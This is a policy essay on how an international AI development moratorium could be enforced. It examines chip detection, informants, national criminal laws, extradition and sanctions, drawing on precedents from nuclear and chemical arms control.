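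A government may also choose not to report a violation because it wants to protect a friendly state. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, despite growing intelligence about Pakistan's bomb programme. If Dutch intelligence discovered an undeclared cluster in the United States, the Dutch government would have similar reasons to say nothing.

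Miotti's Article VIII would require the Dutch government to report a violation, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would let it choose. This difference would matter less in practice because it would be hard to prove what the Dutch had known. A duty to report would still give them an excuse, since they could tell Washington that the treaty left them no choice. A confidential channel to the agency would let them avoid that conversation altogether.

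The third obstacle is the need to protect spies and surveillance methods. American, British and French intelligence services watched for several years as Iran built a second enrichment plant, at Fordow. They gave the IAEA the details only in September 2009, days after Iran had told the agency about the plant, apparently because it had realised that the three countries knew. The delay was understandable, since they might have lost their source by reporting earlier, but it left the IAEA unaware of the site for years.

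The health regulations allow WHO to keep a source confidential when it has good reason. Scher and colleagues promise informants and governments secure channels, but they also require the agency to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. They could limit what is passed on by letting a government report only a location and a date. The agency could then buy its own satellite pictures or ask the host country about electricity use, and build a case that didn't depend on the original source. The United States did something like this in 1993, when it released pictures of North Korea that the IAEA could show to its board.

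### Finding the chips

The largest AI projects would be about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant, and probably harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, and about twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so the site would need roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory. A hundred need about as much as a supermarket, and the drafters expect the search to become quite difficult below that number.

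Independent researchers already do some of this work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of the biggest data centres. But the owners are not hiding these data centres, and many advertise them to investors. Nobody outside government has shown how often such methods would find a site that a competent state had tried to conceal.

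The draft allows anyone to own 16 H100s without declaring them. Scher and colleagues calculate that these would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. These times are half those in the first section because the drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast. So a small company could break the monitoring rule in a week, probably without anyone outside noticing. That is tolerable as long as models trained with so little compute are harmless, but they may not stay harmless if algorithms keep improving.

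Inspectors would know where the chips in declared data centres are, but would still have to work out what the chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities remotely, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

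In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. These include security features inside the chips, separate devices that monitor them, and whistleblower programmes. Because the methods overlap, a violator would have to defeat several at once. However, they warn that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the tools. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a state that feared being caught, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. A treaty that took effect soon would have to rely on on-site inspectors.

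Investigators would also need to find a violation early enough for governments to respond. Suppose a hidden cluster needs eight months to produce a dangerous system, and other governments need six months to respond. That leaves two months for detection. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding the cluster in any month, they have a 57% chance of finding it within eight months, but only a 19% chance within two. To have a 60% chance of finding it within two months, they would need a 37% chance each month. Secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran went on for years before anyone exposed it, so a moratorium that depended on the same detection methods would need them to work much faster.

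### Finding the research

Research is harder to detect than training because it may need very little equipment. For example, *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, who trained their larger model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips. They estimated that this took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Researchers could therefore make an equally important invention without breaking any limit on training.

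The group would have more trouble finding out whether its idea worked in large models, since many methods that help small ones are useless at scale. Testing the idea would require more chips, which would make the group easier to find. But the group could also write the idea down and wait, or give it to a government that had a secret data centre.

Investigators could start with the 5,000 or so technical staff at leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues reached that figure by counting the 2,708 contributors named for six recent models and allowing for companies that do not publish lists. The core group may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. An intelligence service could notice if several dozen of them moved to the same town.

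In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The moratorium would remove this kind of clue, because everyone would stop publishing restricted research at once. The 5,000 are also only the people with the most relevant experience today. By the same estimate, millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might come from someone who has never worked for a large company.

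A determined intelligence service would probably notice a large research project, but Scher and colleagues accept that it might miss a small one. Their ban on research would therefore depend less on surveillance than on most researchers obeying the law and colleagues reporting those who don't.

### What informants can add

Informants gave investigators some of their best evidence in Iraq and the Soviet Union, but they rarely came forward. If the main civilian branch of the Soviet biological programme had 30,000 staff for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it produced one senior defector per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of producing one in a year. This calculation is crude, since the programme began smaller and many of its workers knew little about its purpose. But it suggests that informants would be rare in closed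 countries, where people can't easily travel or contact a foreign official.

Open societies leak much more. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had written to the company's board about an advance called Q*. It later linked Q* to the reasoning research behind the o1 model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. If each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a violation each year, a project with 500 staff would have a 39% chance of exposure within a year, while a group of eight would have less than a 1% chance. Whistleblower protection is therefore most useful against a large company in a free country, and least useful against a small group or a dictatorship's secret project.

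Informants can also lie, particularly when a treaty offers them asylum. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story to justify the 2003 invasion, though American officials had never interviewed him, and he admitted in 2011 that he had invented it. Inspectors can test a claim about hidden chips by going to the building and counting them, but a claim that three colleagues have discovered a forbidden algorithm is much harder to test, so an agency should want documents or a second witness before it acts.

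### Evidence that would settle the question

Governments could test much of this before signing a treaty. Two friendly countries could run a contest in which one hides clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and the other searches for them with its real intelligence services. If the searchers found all 20 clusters of a given size, they could be 95% confident that their true success rate was above 86%. The time they took would matter as much as the number they found. If they had found only half of the 1,000-chip clusters after two months, enforcing the treaty's 16-chip limit would depend mostly on informants and honest owners.

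A similar trial could test the ban on research. A company could ask a few volunteers to work on an agreed topic in secret, while auditors who hadn't been told interviewed staff and read work logs. A ban would be much more credible if the auditors usually noticed the secret work. If they didn't, the ban's supporters would have to show that small groups can't make dangerous advances without a large computer.

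Old intelligence files could show how long governments wait to report what they detect. Governments could publish when they learned about Natanz, Fordow and other secret sites, and when they told the IAEA. If they usually waited for years, a duty to inform an AI agency would probably add little to what the United States and China found out for themselves. The new incident line between the two countries may provide more recent evidence. It would be encouraging if either used it to report an embarrassing failure that the other could not have discovered.

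## Would states punish their own researchers and companies?

Finding a violator achieves little if the violator's government does nothing. Prosecutors can normally charge a researcher or company only for conduct that the national parliament has already made a crime. Most governments eventually pass the laws that arms control treaties require, but they have often been reluctant to enforce them against people whose work they valued.

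### Turning a treaty into criminal law

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a detailed model. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, including by passing criminal laws. Those laws must also cover its nationals abroad. Parties must give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", and each must set up a national authority to deal with other parties and the OPCW, the treaty's implementing body.

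The duty to cover acts abroad extends only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a Canadian company trained a forbidden model in Malaysia, a moratorium with this wording would require Canada to be able to charge the company's Canadian engineers, but wouldn't require the same for the company itself. Drafters could fix this by extending the duty to companies registered in the country. They could also replace "appropriate" with a deadline and a list of what parties must hand over, such as server logs and payment records.

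The Biological Weapons Convention is vaguer. The UN disarmament office's page *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes Article IV, which requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent these weapons wherever it has jurisdiction or control. The article doesn't mention criminal law or nationals abroad. Miotti's draft AI treaty has the same weakness.

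The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which orders every state to act against private weapons-makers, is also vague. It calls for "appropriate effective laws" but, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* points out, does not require sanctions or any other enforcement mechanism. A committee of Council members oversees it.

Governments have been slow to comply with all three. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported passing laws by 31 July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, but only 130 had covered everything that the OPCW considers the minimum. In 132, the laws fully applied to nationals abroad. The number with complete laws had risen by 23 since 2013, and at that rate the remaining 63 would need about another 33 years. These figures rely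 on governments' own reports, and of the 27 that had reported no law, only nine answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

Laws against biological weapons were rarer still in 2012. VERTIC, a London non-profit that works on treaty verification, surveyed 141 states and reported in its *MSP 2012 Statement* (2012) that 34 of them punished the development of biological weapons. Seven of the nine Western states did so, but only five of the 46 African ones. Such laws have since become more common. De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, found a clear increase over 18 years, which coincided with Resolution 1540. The resolution may have caused some of the increase, though governments were also more worried about terrorism after 2001.

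Most of the delay probably has ordinary causes. A paper published by CBW Events, a website on the history of chemical and biological weapons, mentions competition for parliamentary time and a lack of money to enforce laws once they exist. A moratorium could still work with some delays, because most countries have few advanced chips. But a researcher who wanted to avoid prosecution could move to a country with no law, so missing laws would matter more for research than for training.

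A moratorium would also need laws that governments can update quickly. In November 2019, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added new substances to the list with the strictest controls. The change bound all parties from June 2020. By July 2025, according to the OPCW, the laws of only 82 countries reflected it, while 99 countries had not made the change or had not told the OPCW about it. Some national laws refer to the convention's list, but others copy it, so parliament or a ministry may have to amend the copy each time the list changes.

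An AI law should therefore refer to the training threshold currently in force under the treaty instead of stating a number. Cross-references also need careful drafting. An article in VERTIC's *Background documents* describes how an error in American biological weapons law led to the collapse of criminal charges in 2018 against a man in Georgia accused of possessing ricin. A badly drafted amendment had left ricin off the list of substances that the offence covered. Congress corrected the mistake the following year.

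### Suspects who flee

Neither draft AI treaty contains the duty to "extradite or prosecute" found in the 1984 UN Convention against Torture. Under that convention, a party with a suspected torturer in its territory must immediately make a preliminary inquiry. If it does not extradite the suspect, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the torture happened elsewhere and involved none of its nationals.

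The case of Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, tested that duty. During his rule, his security police tortured and killed thousands of people. He fled to Senegal in 1990, and a Senegalese judge indicted him in 2000, but higher courts threw out the case because Senegal had never given its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad. Senegal changed its law in 2007. Meanwhile, Belgium had asked Senegal to extradite him, without success, so in 2009 it sued Senegal in the International Court of Justice.

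The Court ruled in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) that Senegal had breached the convention and had to submit Habré's case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. It rejected Senegal's excuses, which included a lack of money and its own courts' decisions. It also held that the duty to prosecute did not depend on an extradition request. Belgium did not have to show that Habré had harmed it in particular, because every party has an interest in the others' compliance.

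If a moratorium contained the same duty, Norway could sue a country that sheltered a fugitive researcher, even if the researcher had never been to Norway. This would work only if the moratorium gave the Court jurisdiction, as the Convention against Torture does. Prosecutors may also drop a case if the evidence is too weak, so a government could protect a researcher by making sure the evidence was weak.

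The main problem would be speed. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016, more than 25 years after he fled, but a researcher could pass on a training method in an afternoon. A moratorium would therefore need to make host governments detain suspects and seize their computers within days, and settle where to hold the trial later. Missing laws would also hinder extradition, because extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries.

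### A. Q. Khan and He Jiankui

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through suppliers in several countries. In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian officials intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya.

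Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan was a national hero, and a trial might have revealed which officials had helped him. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. His main associates were treated almost as leniently.

| Person | Role in the network | Country that acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | Pakistan | Pardon in 2004, then house arrest until 2009 |
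| B. S. A. Tahir | Arranged production in Malaysia | Malaysia | Detention without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser | Supplied equipment from South Africa | South Africa | 18-year prison sentence in 2007, all of it suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | German engineer | Germany | Five and a half years in 2008, after an earlier trial had collapsed |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Swiss engineers | Switzerland | 50 and 41 months in 2012, which they had already spent in custody |

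Some of this leniency was due to weak laws. Malaysia, for example, had no comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. Governments also had secrets to protect. The Tinners had worked with the CIA, and the Swiss government shredded much of the evidence before their trial, saying the files contained nuclear weapons designs. Still, legal cooperation sometimes worked, as when Switzerland extradited Lerch to Germany.

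China treated He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, more harshly. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the genes of embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited such pregnancies but carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. He left prison in 2022 and opened a new laboratory in Beijing.

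The case shows that a state can punish a prominent scientist for research within about a year of learning of it. But China acted only after a journalist had exposed the project and scientists around the world had condemned it. Several American scientists had known about He's plans, and at least one knew about the pregnancy, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. Their silence is discouraging for a research ban that would depend on colleagues reporting each other.

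The two governments also had very different interests. Pakistan had needed Khan's centrifuges for its own bomb, while China gained nothing from the twins and was embarrassed by them. A researcher who found a much cheaper way to train AI models would be in a position more like Khan's if the government wanted superintelligence, and more like He Jiankui's if the government feared it. A moratorium can't rely on every government continuing to fear superintelligence, so other countries would need some way to check how each one applies its laws.

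### Grading governments on results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has the most developed method for checking whether governments enforce their own laws. It has about 40 members, and together with its regional partners it covers more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other countries first check whether a government's laws meet the FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit for about two weeks, interviewing police and bankers and looking at investigations, convictions and confiscated money to find out whether the laws work. The FATF publishes a report that grades the country's laws and their effectiveness separately.

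A country that does badly gets time to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an agreed plan for getting off it. A separate "black list" of the worst cases has long included Iran and North Korea. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks read its lists and become more cautious about dealing with the countries on them.

Pakistan, which had pardoned Khan, responded to this pressure. The FATF put it on the grey list in June 2018. Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States accuse of planning the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, was then living openly in Lahore, where the authorities had repeatedly detained and released him. In February 2020, days before the FATF was due to review Pakistan's progress, a court sentenced him for financing terrorism. The FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022, after more convictions. The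 political scientist Julia Morse has found that listing made governments across many countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing.

The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the anti-money-laundering system intercepts about 0.1% of criminal money and costs businesses over a hundred times what governments recover. His figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but an AI treaty would need a much better success rate.

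Listing also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments can also misuse the laws that the FATF demands. In 2020 Turkey passed a law that it said met FATF standards on financing weapons of mass destruction, but the law also let the interior ministry suspend the leaders of charities. The FATF still put Turkey on the grey list in 2021. A government could similarly use a ban on AI research to jail a mathematician it wanted to silence, so the reviewers would need to examine wrongful prosecutions as well as failures to prosecute.

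Countries have tried only a gentler version of this in arms control. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes peer reviews under the Biological Weapons Convention, an idea France proposed in 2011. A government invites others to read its laws or visit its facilities, and chooses what they review. These reviews probably help governments that want to improve, but a government with something to hide won't ask for one.

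For a moratorium, compulsory reviews would be better. Reviewers could check how many chips a country's inspectors had counted, what happened to each tip from an informant, and whether anyone had gone to prison. A poor grade could make chip suppliers more cautious, much as a FATF listing does for banks. This would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Similarly, the FATF has never put the United States on its grey list, although its reviewers found in 2016 that American rules on identifying companies' real owners did not comply with its standards.

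### Defining the crime

People must be able to tell in advance whether an act is criminal. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires offences to be clear. Even a numerical limit such as 10^24 FLOP can be unclear, because a developer could stop at 9 × 10^23, save the weights, and begin a "new" run from them. The law could prevent this by counting all the computation that went into a model, but then anyone who adjusted DeepSeek-R1 for a hospital would be over the limit before starting. The law would need a separate limit for further training of existing models.

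Research is harder to define. The Chemical Weapons Convention can list chemicals by name and structure. It has three such lists, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, with the tightest controls on substances such as nerve agents that have very few peaceful uses. A list of banned AI methods would soon be out of date, and violators could use it to find methods to try. The "materially advance" test in the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids both problems but leaves researchers unsure which work is banned.

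An offence defined by a measurable result would be easier to prosecute. For instance, the law could make it a crime to keep working on, or share, a training method that reaches an agreed test score with less than 90% of the usual computation. Since researchers might find such a method by accident, anyone who stopped and reported it within a few days would commit no offence. Researchers could also ask the national authority for a ruling before starting a project and rely on the answer in court. The law would still miss untested theoretical work, but punishing such work is also the hardest to justify.

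Laws against publishing research would face a constitutional problem in the United States. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret no matter who had worked it out. A federal judge blocked the article, fearing that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, *United States v. The Progressive*, and the magazine published the article in November.

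One judge accepted that an extreme danger may justify censorship, but no higher court ruled on the question. The argument for censoring AI research would usually be weaker than in that case, because a paper on efficient training also helps people build translation software and medical models. A treaty would not change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights.

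Censorship would also have to work quickly. The secret in Morland's article took six months to become public, while a researcher today could post a new algorithm online before officials had heard of it. Governments could more safely restrict conduct by banning the experiments, denying researchers the chips and ending funding for the work. They could also restrict what employees of AI companies disclose, since courts already allow many limits on people who have agreed to keep secrets. The proposed ban on teaching and publishing would be the part of the treaty most likely to fail in an American court.

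### Penalties and paid work

Penalties that rise with the size of the violation would help with both aims of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX*, proportionality and deterrence. If training with 2 × 10^24 FLOP carried the same prison sentence as training with 10^27, a developer who had already crossed the limit would have little reason to stop. A company that registered its chips late might pay a fine, while executives who knowingly approved a large forbidden run could go to prison. In either case, the authorities should also take the chips and the model.

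Very long prison sentences would probably add little deterrence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Governments could raise that likelihood by granting immunity to the first participant who confesses. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first company to report a price-fixing cartel before an investigation has begun. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Like a cartel, a forbidden training run needs several people to keep quiet, and each would worry that another might confess first.

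Researchers might also obey more readily if they had other work. The drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, through which the United States, the European Union, Japan and others funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the centre grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 article and found that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. This is encouraging, but the survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and the grants may have gone to people who already preferred to work with the West.

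Such schemes can pay the wrong people. American auditors reviewed projects in a similar programme, run by the Department of Energy, and reported in 2007 that over half of the scientists involved had never claimed any experience with weapons. Russia later withdrew from the Moscow centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

AI researchers would cost more to employ than Soviet physicists, who sometimes went months without pay. Paying $1 million a year to each of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies would cost $5 billion, which is less than half of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026. Governments could afford that, but it is less clear what the researchers would work on. Many would want to make AI safe, but some safety research also makes AI more capable, so the scheme could end up paying for the work it was meant to replace. Working on medicine or verifying the treaty would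 be safer. Money also wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to be the first to build superintelligence.

### Signs that a government means it

A government could pass a good law, set up a national authority and report no prosecutions for ten years. This might mean that everyone obeyed the law or that nobody looked for violations. Britain's annual public report on its Chemical Weapons Act lets outsiders see what officials did, but a government could publish a similar report and leave out the embarrassing parts.

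Undercover tests would be harder to fake. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used them to test compliance with the rules on anonymous companies for their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as customers, some of whom sounded like terrorists or corrupt officials, and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in over 180 countries that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in the United States, which few people would have guessed from reading the laws.

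Parties to a moratorium could agree in advance to similar tests. Reviewers might set up a company and try to rent enough chips for a forbidden run, or buy 32 H100s without registering them, and see whether the police came. Suppose a diligent government has an 80% chance of catching each attempt and a negligent one has a 20% chance. The diligent government would then be 64 times as likely as the negligent one to catch exactly four out of five attempts. Even a few tests could therefore be very informative, provided nobody warned the police.

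These tests would show whether a government enforces the law against people it has no ties to, but reviewers would have to look at real cases to learn whether it would act against those it favours. They could ask whether prosecutors had ever charged a company that held military contracts, whether the people convicted had served their sentences, and whether the government had investigated a tip from a rival as thoroughly as one from an ally. It might take several years for there to be enough cases to judge. Until then, other parties would have reason to keep watching a country's largest data centres themselves, even if its laws looked good.

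## Would other states act together against a violating state?

When a government runs a forbidden project itself, or refuses to stop one, only other governments can punish it. Most arms control treaties give them a procedure for doing so, and some of the sanctions they have imposed were severe. But governments have usually taken years to agree on sanctions, and the UN Security Council has never imposed any on one of its permanent members.

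### From a question to sanctions

The treaty agency or another party usually begins by asking the suspected state for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency's governing body can vote to find the state in non-compliance. It may then withdraw some membership benefits, such as technical aid or voting rights. In serious cases it refers the matter to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions.

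No government has a veto in the early steps. The IAEA's 35-member board can find a state in non-compliance by a majority vote. But the Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to act, and any of the five permanent members can block a decision. The UN Charter requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain only on proposals to settle it peacefully, so a permanent member may vote on measures to punish it.

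Between 1991 and 2011, the IAEA's board found six states in non-compliance. Romania and Libya had admitted their violations, so the board reported them to the UN Security Council for information only. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait. The Council later imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, but did nothing about Syria's secret reactor. None of the six was a close American ally at the time. South Korea, which was a close ally, admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. The quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, so the leniency may have been fair, but a rival of the United States might not have received it.

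### Iran

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after an exile group exposed the plant at Natanz, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions that December. It added three more rounds by June 2010. The IAEA also suspended 22 of its 55 technical aid projects in the country. Over the same years, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to many thousands.

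The most damaging sanctions came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In July 2015 Iran agreed to give up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Sanctions probably helped produce this deal, but the United States also had to accept that Iran would keep enriching some uranium. The deal also came more than nine years after the referral.

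The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal expected that Russia or China might veto any new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they made the old sanctions return by default. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains that a participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to stop them.

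President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. According to Dawn's *Bid to lift UNSC nuclear sanctions on Iran fails to pass* (2025), only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. A second attempt failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

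Russia and China could not stop the sanctions, but they have made them harder to enforce. They say the Western governments lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal first. They have blocked the appointment of a chair for the committee that should oversee the sanctions. The UN Secretary-General proposed members for a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved them, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. The United States now wants a new body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

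The same thing has happened in trade law. Since 1995, a government that loses a World Trade Organization case has been unable to block the ruling on its own. But the United States refused to approve new judges for the organisation's appeal body, which stopped working in December 2019, so a losing government can now appeal to a body with no judges. A snapback clause in an AI treaty would need to keep inspectors and committee chairs in office until somebody replaced them.

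A snapback provision would also need to last as long as the ban. The three European governments used snapback only weeks before the resolution containing it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Iran told the UN on 2 December 2026 that everything under the resolution had lapsed on the October expiry date, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

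Iran has meanwhile gone through the first steps again. The IAEA's board found it in breach in 2025, the day before Israel attacked its nuclear sites, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a finding to June 2026, after Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The board then made a new referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral and, in October, against putting the matter on the Council's agenda, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). They lost the October vote because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but they could still block any new measures. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted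 nuclear material from peaceful activity* says the IAEA reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material.

### North Korea

The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, after the country refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. A 1994 deal with the United States then froze its plutonium production for eight years.

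After the deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving after all, and claimed it had only one day of notice left to serve. The board referred the case to the Council a second time the next month. The Council did not impose its main sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

These sanctions became severe only in 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned most North Korean exports. South Korea's trade agency estimated that exports fell by 86% in 2018. By then North Korea had tested six nuclear bombs, and it has not given up any of its weapons since.

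Even binding sanctions depend on neighboring countries to enforce them. In 2017 China and Russia voted for a resolution that required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, estimate that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still abroad in 2026, nearly all in China and Russia. In their joint statement, which appears in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), they also estimate that the workers earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025 and say that Russia disguises some of them as students.

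The 11 governments do this monitoring themselves because Russia vetoed the UN's own panel of experts in March 2024. MSMT's full report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), relies on public sources and on what the governments' own officials know. The governments notified 35 countries of the findings before publishing them, which is fairer than a surprise accusation, but China and Russia can still dismiss the team as a group of rivals. The UN's sanctions committee still exists, and it amended its sanctions list in November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). A few weeks earlier, North Korea said that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions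 as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give a year's notice and disable its chips, but North Korea ignored much lighter obligations. A stronger clause would automatically stop all chip supplies to a party on the day it gave notice, and resume them only if it decided to stay.

### Syria

In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed more than 1,000 people, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria used chemical weapons again, but imposing them would require another vote. In August 2016 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on two towns. Nine Council members voted for sanctions the following February, but Russia and China vetoed them. Russia also vetoed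 the renewal of the investigators' mandate, so it expired that November.

The OPCW has no veto, so its members could do more. In June 2018 they gave it the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. No member had been punished this way before, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, and it did not make President Assad declare his hidden weapons. Syria regained its vote in July 2026 because rebels had overthrown him and the new government was cooperating. OPCW inspectors now have a permanent presence in the country, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

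### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made membership much more valuable by restricting trade with outsiders. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from outsiders, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying their refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many such goods, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the limits to avoid the trade ban, because the Protocol let parties trade with an outsider that could show it was complying. An AI treaty could include a similar clause for Taiwan's chip factories.

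Poorer countries got ten extra years to phase out CFCs and, from 1991, a fund to pay for doing so. The fund has since spent billions of dollars. China and India joined once the parties had agreed on the fund. The threat to trade alone might not have persuaded them, since both had large domestic markets and could make CFCs themselves.

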